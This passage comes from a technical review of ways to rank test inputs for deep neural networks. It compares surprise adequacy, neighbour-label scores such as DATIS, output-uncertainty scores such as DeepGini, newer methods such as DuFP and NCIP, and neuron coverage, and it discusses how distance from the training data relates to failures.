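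Surprise coverage is therefore a coverage criterion, even though distance from the training data defines its targets. It is also poor for ordering a whole test set, because each input has one score and can fill only one interval. As a result, all the inputs below the bound tie under CTM, and CAM can choose at most n inputs before no new intervals remain.

Kim and colleagues set an upper bound on surprise because they think a good test should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". A photograph of a traffic sign would score as highly surprising for an animal classifier, but the classifier's failure on it would be of little interest. The method has no rule for deciding when an input is too surprising to be relevant, and they chose the bounds by hand for each network. For LSA, the bounds ranged from 5 for one driving network to 2,000 for the digit classifier.

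To support spreading tests across the range of surprise, they trained networks further on 100 altered images, drawn from the lowest quarter of that range, the lowest half, the lowest three quarters or all of it. Drawing from the whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. But every group could include unsurprising images, so the experiment never compared images from across the range with only the most surprising ones.

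The Hyundai study came closer to that comparison. Kim and colleagues retrained the network with extra images chosen from the most surprising 30%, from the least surprising 30%, or at random. With 1,675 extra images, the overlap score for vehicle bodies rose from 0.383 to 0.433 for the surprising images, 0.431 for the unsurprising ones and 0.425 for the random ones. With 5,025 extra images, the random ones did best, at 0.442 against 0.439 for the surprising ones. They trained each version only once, so gaps this small could be due to chance. Neither experiment measured how many failures someone would have found by labelling the chosen tests.

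### What the neighbours' labels add

Surprise scores don't use the correct labels of the training data, although the developers already have them. *Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes DATIS, a method that uses those labels. DATIS finds the k training inputs nearest to a new input and checks whether their labels support the network's answer.

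Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, give the formulas. Each neighbour t has a weight that shrinks with its distance from x,

w(t) = exp(−‖a(x) − a(t)‖²/τ),

where τ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls. The support for a class is the total weight of the neighbours with that label, divided by the total weight of all k neighbours. If the network predicts class m, then

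DATIS(x) = (highest support for any class other than m) / (support for m).

Suppose a network classifies an image as a 4, with k = 3 and τ = 1. The nearest neighbour is a 4 at a squared distance of 1, and the other two are 9s, each at a squared distance of 2. The weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.135, so the support is 0.58 for a 4 and 0.42 for a 9, and the score is 0.74. If the network had predicted a 9, the score would have been 1.36, and the image would have ranked higher. LSA could also change with the predicted class, but only because the comparison group changes; it does not measure which class the neighbours' labels support.

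A DATIS score depends on the labels of the nearest training inputs and the differences between their squared distances, not on how far the input lies from the training data as a whole. Adding 100 to every squared distance in the example multiplies all the weights by the same factor, e⁻¹⁰⁰, which cancels in the division. If a digit classifier reads a photograph of a shoe as a 3 and its nearest training neighbours are all 3s, the photograph's DATIS score is 0, however distant they are, and it goes to the end of the list. LSA and MDSA would put it near the top if its feature vector lay far from those of the training 3s. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) lists DATIS among the measures of uncertainty and treats surprise as a separate group, which fits the formula better than the method's name does. Good results for DATIS are therefore evidence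 for using nearby labels, but only weak evidence for prioritising inputs far from the training data.

After scoring the inputs, DATIS examines the distances among the selected ones and removes those likely to reveal the same fault. This deals with near-identical images, which get similar surprise scores and so end up side by side in a ranking. In experiments on eight combinations of networks and data, Li and colleagues found that the two steps together selected failures better than 15 other methods.

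### Computing cost and the luck of training

For each new input, DSA computes distances to vectors throughout the training set. Ranking the 10,000 MNIST test images against 60,000 training images takes about 600 million distance calculations. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, 2021) rewrote the original program to run much faster, but the number of comparisons still grows with the size of the training set, so they also tried three ways of choosing a subset to compare against.

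Uniform sampling picks training inputs at random, which roughly preserves their distribution. Unsurprising-first sampling keeps the most typical inputs of each class, because DSA depends on single neighbours and one noisy training image can make a strange test image near it look familiar. Neighbour-free sampling drops one of two inputs when the network assigns both to the same class and their vectors are less than a small distance ε apart. Each removal changes the distance to the nearest training vector by at most ε.

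Using only a third of the training data reduced DSA's ability to detect adversarial images by less than 1% under uniform and neighbour-free sampling, and by less than 2% under unsurprising-first sampling. On images with more realistic damage, such as altered contrast, uniform sampling, the simplest of the three, did slightly better than the other two. LSA needed about half the data. These figures come from MNIST, a small and clean dataset, and a random third of a messier dataset might miss rare kinds of image. The figures also measure how well surprise distinguishes altered images from ordinary ones, whether or not the network misclassifies them.

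Weiss and colleagues trained the same network 100 times and found that the performance of LSA and DSA varied between runs. Training starts from random weights, so each run produces somewhat different feature vectors. For adversarial images, LSA's AUROC ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 across the 100 networks, while DSA's varied by 0.023. For the realistically damaged images, LSA's varied by 0.037 and DSA's by 0.014. The order of individual images may change more than these figures suggest, because two networks can reach the same AUROC with quite different rankings.

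They advise computing LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the results. The average is more stable, but it doesn't measure how unusual an image is for the one network that a car maker installs. An image that is unusual for that network may be ordinary for the others, and averaging would then move it down the list.

The amount of computation needed to measure surprise has deterred at least one industrial user. In *Exploring ML testing in practice*, Song, Borg and colleagues (2022) reviewed testing research with engineers from Axis Communications, whose software analyses camera images. One team there tried surprise adequacy as a guide to collecting more data, compared it with other measures and chose a different one, partly because the calculations did not scale to Axis's datasets of 100,000 to 10 million images. With the largest datasets, each new image would require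 some ten million distance calculations. Axis encouraged further research on computing surprise from representative subsets. Sampling and MDSA both reduce the computation, but the review does not mention Axis trying either.

The engineers in the review did not consider surprise adequacy relevant to their product. They develop software that counts people in places such as shopping malls, and its totals only have to be accurate on average. Missing one person in a strange hat hardly changes the daily figure. For the company's security products, however, it matters if the software misses an intruder crawling under the camera. Whether to spend the labelling budget on the most surprising images therefore depends on how serious a rare failure would be, which none of the scores measures.

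### When the training data are out of reach

All these methods need the training data, or at least a summary of them. Often the tester has neither. *DANDI* (Kim and Yoo, 2025) points out that the network may have come from another organisation already trained, or that its training data may be private or under copyright. For many foundation models (large models that one developer trains on very broad data and others adapt), the training data are both unavailable and too large to search. DATIS needs more than surprise does, because it also uses the correct labels. *CAFD* (2026) still describes it as one of the most effective methods based on neighbours.

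Kim and Yoo replaced the missing data with synthetic images. For each class, they gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "A real image of" followed by the class name, ran the generated images through the network, and computed LSA against the resulting feature vectors. They then compared this ranking of real test images with the ranking obtained from the true training data. The average rank correlation was 0.881 on CIFAR-10 and 0.852 on 15 classes of ImageNet.

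Synthetic images can differ from the real ones in ways that weaken the results. CIFAR-10's "truck" class excludes pickup trucks, but the original prompt did not exclude them. Changing the prompt to "a big truck" raised the correlation for that class from 0.783 to 0.820. The synthetic images also seem more typical than the real ones, since the CIFAR-10 network classified 82.60% of them correctly, compared with 77.06% of the real test images.

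More seriously, synthetic images can't reproduce gaps in the training data. If a developer's training images contained no snow but the generator often draws snowy roads, a snowy test image would look familiar, and the tester would label it late. The score would then measure an image's distance from the generator's typical road image, and would fail to reveal the gap that ranking by distance should expose. High correlations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet don't rule this out, because neither dataset was chosen for having such gaps. Kim and Yoo tested only LSA, and only on image classifiers, leaving text for later work.

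A company that adapts someone else's model usually has only a small training set of its own. Distance from this set is a poor predictor of failure, because an image unlike anything in it may still resemble images used to train the original model. MetaSel therefore uses both models. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues train a small network to predict failures from the class scores of the original and adapted models, the differences between them, and an estimate from each model of how unusual the input is compared with its training data. They expect an input that is unusual only for the adapted model to be less likely to be misclassified than one that is unusual for both. MetaSel needs labelled images from the new task and labelled test images from the old one, but not the original training set. On 68 adapted image classifiers, it found more failures than ten other methods, including DATIS and all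 three surprise scores.

Another method, nearest neighbour smoothing, needs no training data. It averages the class probabilities for an input with those of its nearest neighbours among the other unlabelled tests, then ranks the inputs by how uncertain the averaged probabilities are. It therefore can't take into account how far an input is from the training data. If the network is confidently wrong about a whole group of similar images, the averaged probabilities will be confidently wrong too.

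Distance from the training data is harder to measure for language models that write free text, because they have no short list of classes for which a tester could generate typical examples or compute separate means. A tester can still measure distance from a chosen set of reference texts, much as RACC builds its coverage criteria from 100 harmful prompts. But a high score then means only that a text is unlike the reference set, and the model may have trained on thousands of texts like it.

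## Which rankings find failures first

Coverage and distance depend on a network's internal activations, while output uncertainty depends only on its predicted class probabilities. Uncertainty scores take little compute and need no training data, and few other rankings have done better in experiments that count failures.

### Scores from the class probabilities

The best-known of these scores is DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2019. For an input x with class probabilities p₁, …, p_N,

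DeepGini(x) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²).

DeepGini is the chance that two classes drawn at random using these probabilities would differ. It is 0 when one class has a probability of 1, and it reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/N, only when all N classes are equally likely. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with four inputs and three classes. The table's last two columns add two simpler scores, one based on the highest probability and one on the margin between the two highest.

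| Input | Class probabilities | DeepGini | 1 − highest probability | 1 − margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

All three scores give the order D, A, C, B. They always agree when there are only two classes, because each then depends only on the highest probability, but they can differ when there are more. For example, DeepGini ranks an input with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 ahead of one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while the margin ranks them the other way round. Entropy, an older measure from information theory, behaves much like DeepGini. Feng and colleagues preferred DeepGini's sum of squares mainly because it is simpler.

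A ranking uses only the order of the scores, so the probabilities don't have to be accurate. A network can be far too confident on every image and still produce a perfect ranking, as long as it is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. The ranking gets worse when the network is confident in wrong answers, because those failures go to the end of the list.

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with coverage-based orderings, using a version of APFD rescaled so that the best possible order scores 1 and the worst scores 0. With the small network LeNet-5 and the MNIST test images, DeepGini scored 0.984. Surprise coverage scored 0.658, k-multisection coverage 0.599, and neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 about 0.385.

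The coverage-additional method (CAM) did poorly partly because it ran out of targets. Together, 22 of the 10,000 images activated every neuron that the whole test set could activate at that threshold. With k-multisection coverage and 1,000 sections per neuron, the targets lasted for 8,814 images, but computing the order took more than nine hours.

Top-k coverage's score of 0.023 in the comparison looks wrong. It implies that the reverse order would have been nearly perfect, but with k = 1, CAM reaches maximum coverage after 86 images, and a random order of the rest would score about 0.5. The low score probably comes from how the program ordered tied images and has little to do with coverage. An independent program later scored 49.75% with the same criterion on MNIST.

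### The 2022 replication

That program belongs to a much larger study by Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*. They compared 39 rankings, of which 24 were based on neuron coverage, ten on surprise and five on output uncertainty, including DeepGini. The four tasks were classifying MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDB film reviews, which a small transformer sorted into positive and negative. Because chance in training can change a score, they trained each network 100 times and averaged the results. They wrote their programs without looking at the original code, to avoid copying its mistakes.

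The table gives APFD in percent on the ordinary test sets. The surprise scores are raw, with the most surprising input first.

| Ranking | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 86.4 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| 1 − highest probability | 98.2 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| DSA | 92.5 | 76.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 1,060 s |
| MDSA | 89.9 | 64.3 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 60 s |
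| LSA | 87.5 | 61.0 | 49.8 | 55.8 | 152 s |
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 38.6 | 41.3 | 48.6 | 26.5 | 11 s |

DeepGini beat every surprise and coverage ranking in the table on all four tasks. But it did no better than ranking tests by 1 minus the highest class probability, a simple baseline that researchers often leave out. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference among the scores computed directly from the class probabilities.

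LSA measures only how sparse the training data are around an input, and on CIFAR-10 it did no better than a random order. DSA, the best of the three surprise scores, also reflects how close the input is to a class boundary, which is roughly what output uncertainty measures. Some of DSA's success may therefore have little to do with distance from the training data.

Neuron coverage had an APFD below 50% on every task, so it put failures later than a random order would. Reversing an order turns an APFD of s into 1 − s, so on the film reviews the reversed coverage order would have scored 73.5%, the same as DeepGini. The most likely explanation is that inputs the network classifies confidently also activate more neurons strongly, so a tester who starts with the highest-coverage inputs starts with the easiest ones.

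The time difference is an obstacle only with the very large datasets that companies such as Axis have. DSA needed about 18 minutes to rank an MNIST test set, which is little compared with the effort of labelling even a few hundred images.

Weiss and Tonella also built harder test sets by adding damaged inputs, such as blurred pictures and reviews with typing errors. On the harder Fashion-MNIST set, the distance measure DSA nearly caught up with DeepGini, scoring 71.5% to DeepGini's 72.4%. On the harder MNIST set, DeepGini scored 87.8% and DSA 69.7%. Strong neuron activation coverage, which is based on activations above the training range, slightly beat DSA there with 70.4%. It scored only 51.3% on the ordinary digits, so it seems to detect damage to the images more than mistakes on ordinary ones.

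A fifth uncertainty score, Monte Carlo dropout, comes from running the network many times with random neurons switched off and measuring how often the answers disagree. With 200 runs per input, it was the best method on the damaged digits, at 90.6%, but it took 221 seconds. On the ordinary film reviews it scored 60.4%, 13 points below DeepGini.

### Choosing data for retraining

When Weiss and Tonella used the same rankings to choose data for retraining, DSA caught up with the uncertainty scores. They retrained each network on the top-ranked inputs and compared it with one retrained on the same number of random inputs. On the test sets with damaged inputs, the accuracy gains over random selection, in percentage points, were:

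| Ranking | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.89 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| DSA | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 2) | −1.87 | −1.96 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The differences between DSA and the simple uncertainty scores were not statistically significant. Weiss and Tonella suggest that the best ranking might differ between the two tasks because a tester looking for failures wants inputs that the network gets wrong, while a developer choosing training data wants inputs that the training set represents poorly.

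Comparison with random selection shows that all the gains are small. On MNIST, adding random inputs already raised accuracy from 93.68% to 95.52%. Feng and colleagues reported that networks retrained on inputs selected by DeepGini reached 96% accuracy on average, compared with 83% to 85% for inputs selected by coverage, but they did not test random selection. They also retrained and tested on adversarial images, which are far more uniform than the failures a deployed network is likely to have.

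### Combining ambiguity with distance

Ranking by uncertainty misses an odd input that the network classifies confidently, while ranking by distance misses an ordinary-looking input that lies between two classes. Li and colleagues, in the 2026 paper *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, combine the two in a method called DuFP. It estimates both properties from the feature vectors of the training data and their correct labels and, unlike DeepGini, doesn't use the class probabilities.

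For each class, the method finds the distance r from the new input to its k-th nearest training vector in that class, where k grows with the size of the class. A short distance means that the class is dense around the input. If all the classes are the same size and the layer has d neurons, then

ambiguity = (r for the predicted class / r for its closest rival)ᵈ, and

atypicality is proportional to (r for the predicted class)ᵈ.

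DuFP takes the logarithm of each score and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 over the test set. The final score is

(1 − λ) · ambiguity + λ · atypicality,

with λ = 0.2 by default. For a test set of only three images, the calculation looks like this:

| Image | r, predicted class | r, closest rival | Ambiguity | Atypicality | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
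| R | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

Ambiguity alone ranks P and Q equally, although Q is three times as far from its class. Atypicality alone would rank Q first, ahead of R, which is equally close to two classes. The mixed score ranks R first, Q second and P last.

Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image datasets and two text datasets, each in an ordinary, a damaged and an adversarial version. Compared with 22 other rankings, it had the highest APFD in 14 of these 18 settings and the second highest in the other four. When they varied λ, the best results came from mixing the ambiguity and atypicality scores. They describe ambiguity as the main signal and atypicality as a correction. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, their validation procedure chose λ = 0.01, which gives distance almost no weight. They attribute this to having few training images per class in a feature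 space with many dimensions.

DuFP's improvement over DeepGini averages 2.4 percentage points on the ordinary test sets, 1.5 on the damaged ones and 6.7 on the adversarial ones. If distance were especially good at catching failures on unfamiliar inputs, the gain should be larger on damaged inputs than on ordinary ones. Not all of the gain comes from distance, since DuFP also uses the labels of nearby training inputs, which DeepGini ignores.

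Other recent methods improved little on the uncertainty methods in this comparison. The uncertainty methods had average ranks between 5.8 and 8.3 across the settings, while the newer methods designed to find failures had average ranks between 5.8 and 10.7. Without its step for removing near-duplicates, DATIS narrowly beat DuFP on the ordinary DBPedia texts but ranked behind DeepGini on most of the other datasets.

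### A poor test of surprise

In the same study, surprise looks almost useless for ranking tests. Most surprise measures scored close to 50%, and the per-class version of DSA scored 49.3% on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images. Weiss and Tonella had measured 76.7% for DSA on the same dataset in 2022, though with different networks.

The likely reason is that Li and colleagues converted the scores into surprise coverage and ranked with CAM, instead of putting the most surprising inputs first. CAM picks inputs from intervals across the whole range of surprise, including the least surprising ones, until it has no more intervals to fill, so one would expect an order close to random.

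In Weiss and Tonella's results for identical networks on ordinary MNIST images, DSA scored 92.5% as a raw ranking and roughly 65% through surprise coverage. Elsewhere in the paper they call the coverage versions only "mildly inferior", which doesn't fit a gap of 27 points. The average improvement of at least 48% that Li and colleagues report over surprise methods is therefore better evidence about surprise coverage than about distance. Their experiment with λ is fairer to distance, because setting λ to 1 ranks inputs by raw atypicality. That ranking did worse than the mixture, but it was not the one used in the main comparison.

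### Adversarial test sets

Neuron coverage came first in one of the 18 settings. On the adversarial version of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it scored 69.4%, ahead of DuFP at 65.8% and DeepGini at 50.3%. On adversarial Fashion-MNIST it came second. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes may happen to trigger rare internal states.

That explanation doesn't fit SVHN well, because neuron coverage scored almost as high on the ordinary images, 67.0%, as on the adversarial ones. It ranked first on the adversarial images because the other methods' scores fell sharply. DeepGini had scored 88.7% on the ordinary images. On Fashion-MNIST, coverage's score did change, from 31.9% on ordinary images to 63.5% on adversarial ones. A tester who doesn't know what the test set contains can't tell whether to start with the inputs that have the highest coverage or the lowest.

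Weiss and Tonella left adversarial images out of their study because they thought such images gave uncertainty scores an unfair advantage. Many attacks change an image only until the network's answer flips, so the wrong class ends up only slightly more probable than the right one. DeepGini ranks such near-ties highly. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, it scored 0.991 on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial digits.

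In the newer results, by contrast, DeepGini fell to about 50% on the adversarial versions of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although it still reached 84.3% on ImageNet-100. Some of the attacks that Li and colleagues used, such as PGD, take repeated steps to increase the network's error. These steps can push an image so far past the class boundary that the network gives the wrong answer with high confidence. Whether adversarial images help or hurt uncertainty scores therefore seems to depend on the attack and its settings.

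Weiss and Tonella's other objection, that adversarial images differ from the images that cause ordinary failures, still stands. An attacker's program uses the network's own weights to compute each change to an image, while the changes caused by rain or a dirty lens don't depend on those weights. So when one ranking outperforms others on adversarial images, that is weak evidence that it will find ordinary failures sooner.

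### Using the history of training

A network's saved training history can also help identify likely failures. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class cluster around their average, and the class averages spread out at nearly equal angles. The network then behaves almost as if it were choosing the class with the nearest average.

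Developers often save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. The NCIP method measures how evenly the output layer's weights for the different classes are spread in each checkpoint, and picks 30 checkpoints that differ in this spread, always including the last. It runs every test input through all 30 and compares each checkpoint's class probabilities with those of the final network. If the final network gives 0.7 and 0.3 and an earlier one gives 0.4 and 0.6, the difference is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. Inputs with a large average difference and a small margin in the final network go first.

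Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 combinations of datasets and networks. Instead of APFD they used the area under the curve of failures found, divided by the area for a perfect order, so a perfect order always scores 1. Averaging their results over the 14 combinations gives:

| Ranking | Whole test set | First 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| NCIP | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| DeepGini | 0.883 | 0.647 |
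| DSA | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| LSA | 0.799 | 0.572 |
| Random | 0.556 | 0.165 |

DSA almost ties with DeepGini over the whole test set, a much better result than in 2022. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they ranked by the raw score, but a result this good suggests that they did. Neural collapse may explain part of the near tie. If a network effectively picks the nearest class average, its class probabilities depend on distances between feature vectors, so DSA and DeepGini use much the same information. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.5% accuracy, the two scored 0.943 and 0.942. But they also scored nearly the same on a film-review network with only 75% accuracy, so a well-trained network can't be the whole explanation. The gap between DSA and LSA appears here too, which again suggests that nearness to a class boundary matters more than sparse training data.

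NCIP needs the checkpoints, so a tester can't use it on a finished network from another company. It also takes longer than DeepGini, up to about six minutes per test set on the largest image networks, plus a few minutes to select the checkpoints. Liu and colleagues tried it on two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125m, using checkpoints from their fine-tuning. They counted a text as a failure if it shared too few words and word pairs with a reference text, which is a crude measure because a good answer can use different words. NCIP was the best method for OPT-125m and close to the best for GPT-2.

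MetaSel, the 2025 method for adapted networks, also combines output uncertainty with estimates of how unusual an input is. The strongest recent rankings tend to combine such signals, and none relies mainly on neuron coverage.

### Whether coverage tracks failures

A coverage criterion that ranks single inputs poorly might still identify good test sets, which is what its designers intended. Several studies have looked for a link between a test set's coverage and its quality.

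In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked each in three ways and retrained it on each set of adversarial images, which gave 100 networks. For every network they computed eight coverage criteria, two measures of robustness, and 15 measures of attack and defence. They found little correlation between coverage and robustness, and raising coverage didn't make networks more robust. But robustness here means resistance to small malicious changes to an image, so the study doesn't show how coverage relates to failures on ordinary inputs.

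In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues changed an attack so that it also aimed for higher neuron coverage. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), the change made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples. If higher coverage led to failures, aiming for it should have helped the attack, or at least not hurt it.

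Yang and colleagues ran their own test with DeepHunter, a program that changes the brightness of images, rotates them or blurs them, and keeps the altered images that raise coverage. They collected altered images that the network misclassified, split them into those that raised coverage and those that didn't, and retrained networks on each group. They found no significant difference between the two sets of retrained networks on 11 measures of quality. The first group should have produced better networks if coverage identified the more valuable failures.

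Attacks that follow the network's gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest, also produced failures at a higher rate than DeepHunter, as expected, since they are designed to cause failures. More surprisingly, retraining on images from these attacks didn't fix the failures that DeepHunter had found, and tended to make them worse, even when DeepHunter could only change pixel values, as the attacks do. The coverage-driven program therefore found fewer failures, but of a different kind. The experiment doesn't show that coverage was the reason, because random alterations without a coverage target might have found them too.

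### Many failures, few faults

The best objection to the ranking experiments is that APFD counts failures, not faults, so a ranking can score well by finding the same fault repeatedly.

Suppose a network fails on 50 of 1,000 images. Snow-covered signs cause 40 of the failures, and the other ten each have a different cause. A ranking that puts the 40 snowy signs first and then the other ten has the highest possible APFD, 0.975. A ranking that starts with one snowy sign and the ten unrelated failures, then orders the rest randomly, has an expected APFD of about 0.60. But a tester who labels only the first 11 images finds all 11 faults with the second ranking and just one with the first.

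Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) make this argument in detail in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* and propose a way to count faults. They use VGG-16, a separate network trained on everyday photographs, to extract a feature vector from each misclassified image. They add the image's correct and predicted classes to the vector, reduce its dimensions, and cluster similar failures, counting each cluster as one fault. For one CIFAR-10 network, 2,880 misclassified training and test images formed 187 clusters.

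To test whether the failures in a cluster have a common cause, the researchers retrained two CIFAR-10 networks on the original training data plus 85% of the images in one cluster, repeating this for each of the ten largest clusters. If the cause is shared, the retraining should also fix the remaining 15%. The retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of those held-out images correctly on average, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore capture something their members share, although fixing one fault partly fixes others.

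Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random test sets at each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared the number of faults in each set with its coverage. They used neuron coverage, the criteria based on training ranges, and surprise coverage. No criterion correlated consistently with faults. For one MNIST network, the correlation between boundary coverage and faults was −0.30 in sets of 100 images and +0.32 in sets of 200. So the reply may be right about APFD, but that would not make coverage a reliable guide to faults. Its authors advocate a rival approach, diversity.

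The researchers prefer geometric diversity, the squared volume that the images' feature vectors span. Two feature vectors of length 1 score 1 if they are at right angles, 0.75 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are identical. Across four networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measure's correlation with the number of faults was between 0.25 and 0.39, which is modest but much steadier than the correlation for coverage. Diversity and the clusters used to count faults both depend on VGG-16 features, so a varied test set might cover more clusters for reasons unrelated to the network under test. To check this, the researchers clustered the whole test set, including the images the network classified correctly. Test sets that covered more of those clusters did not contain more faults, which makes this explanation less likely.

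The clustering also discards failures that don't resemble any others. For SVHN, it left out 213 test images. Some may be mislabelled or unreadable, but some may be rare and serious mistakes that a safety engineer would want to see. Because these are left out, finding them doesn't raise a ranking's fault count.

Liu and colleagues count faults differently. They treat each pair of correct class and wrong answer as one type, so all 4s misread as 9s belong together. With 500 images labelled, or 5% of the test set, NCIP found 374 fault types in a CIFAR-100 network, and DeepGini, its strongest competitor, found 360. Counting this way needs no clustering and is easy to repeat, but it can merge unrelated faults. A 4 with a closed top and a 4 hidden by a smudge may both be misread as 9s, and fixing one fault may not fix the other.

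Neither study settles the dispute between coverage and distance. Liu and colleagues count fault types at equal budgets but include no neuron coverage criterion. Aghababaeyan and colleagues include many coverage criteria, but they compare random test sets instead of rankings and leave out output uncertainty. A decisive experiment would give every ranking the same networks and the same labelling budgets, say 100, 500 and 2,000 images, and count the distinct faults each one finds. It would include raw surprise scores, surprise coverage, a ranking by diversity, and random selection. Because each definition of a fault has its own bias, it would count both clusters and pairs of classes, report isolated failures separately, and retrain the networks to check which failures go away together. Coverage's low APFD would matter much less if it found more faults under those conditions, but if it still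 did no better than random selection, its supporters would need another reason to rank tests by it.

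## Whether distance from the training data signals failure

Ranking by distance also came behind output uncertainty in most of these experiments, but its supporters have an argument that doesn't rest on failure counts:

1. Far from the training data, a network has to extrapolate.
2. Extrapolated answers are unreliable.
3. Testers should therefore check the farthest inputs first.

### Almost every input requires extrapolation

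In the geometric sense, a network interpolates when an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolates when it lies outside. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that with many dimensions, almost no new point falls inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the chance that a new point falls inside approaches 0 as d grows unless the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

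Feature vectors don't escape the problem. Balestriero and colleagues ran three datasets through a network trained on ImageNet, kept a random few of its 512 features, and measured the share of test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

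With all 512 features, a network would be extrapolating on practically every test image, including the thousands that good classifiers get right. So knowing that a network is extrapolating doesn't help a tester choose which images to label.

The argument that distance signals failure has to rest on how far an input is from the training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited", so some inputs may be much farther from the data than others. For a ranking by distance to work, the network only has to be wrong more often on the farther inputs.

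### How errors grow with distance

Distance from the training data often signals failure on altered images. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% on the brightest copies.

Unaltered drawings provide similar evidence. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, a network that matches images with text, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They found the most similar training image for each sketch in a test set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest match was poor, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in the training data.

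Easy subjects may be more common on the web, so the researchers also retrained CLIP with some training images removed. Removing the images most similar to the test set lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number at random. But when they removed only the images that were closer to the test set than anything in ImageNet, accuracy fell on some benchmarks but stayed high overall, so CLIP doesn't depend on near-copies.

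Networks may fail predictably on inputs very far from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that would usually mean nearly equal class probabilities. Ranking tests by output uncertainty would then put those inputs near the top without measuring distance.

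The constant can also be a single class. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026), a study of classifying short genetic sequences, the decisions shifted towards labelling every sequence "Adeno" as the sequences became more distant from the training data. Such failures are easy to find but repetitive.

### Near and wrong, far and right

Even if errors become more common with distance, the two don't coincide. There are four cases:

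| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | an unaltered photograph of a cat, classified as a cat | an unaltered photograph of a frog, classified as something else |
| Far from the training data | a strongly brightened photograph of a cat, still classified as a cat | an aeroplane shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs |

A distance ranking starts with the bottom row. It spends labels on the bright cat and leaves the misread frog for later.

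How much this matters depends on how many inputs of each kind there are. Suppose a pool has 10,000 original CIFAR-10 images and 500 of the brightest copies, with the accuracies that Guérin and colleagues measured. A ranking that puts all the copies first would find about 310 failures in the first 500 labels, against about 45 for a random order. But another 630 failures, two thirds of the total, are among the original images.

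Many of those will be near a class boundary, where a pure distance score can miss them because it ignores the labels of nearby training examples. Suppose a layer has one neuron, and training 4s fill the range from 0 to 1 while training 9s fill the range from 1 to 2, with a gap of 0.01 between neighbours. A sloppy digit at 1.003 is very close to a training example, but the network may well get it wrong. A digit at 3 is 1 unit from the nearest example but well on the 9s' side of the boundary, so it could easily be a 9 in thick ink. The score ranks the thick 9 first and the sloppy digit close to last.

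In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) measured how densely the training data filled the feature space around each input. They used Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to the usual MNIST ones. The ambiguous and clear digits had similar densities, but the entropy of the class probabilities separated them. Entropy did not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs, however, because it could take almost any value on pictures of clothing, which the network had never trained on.

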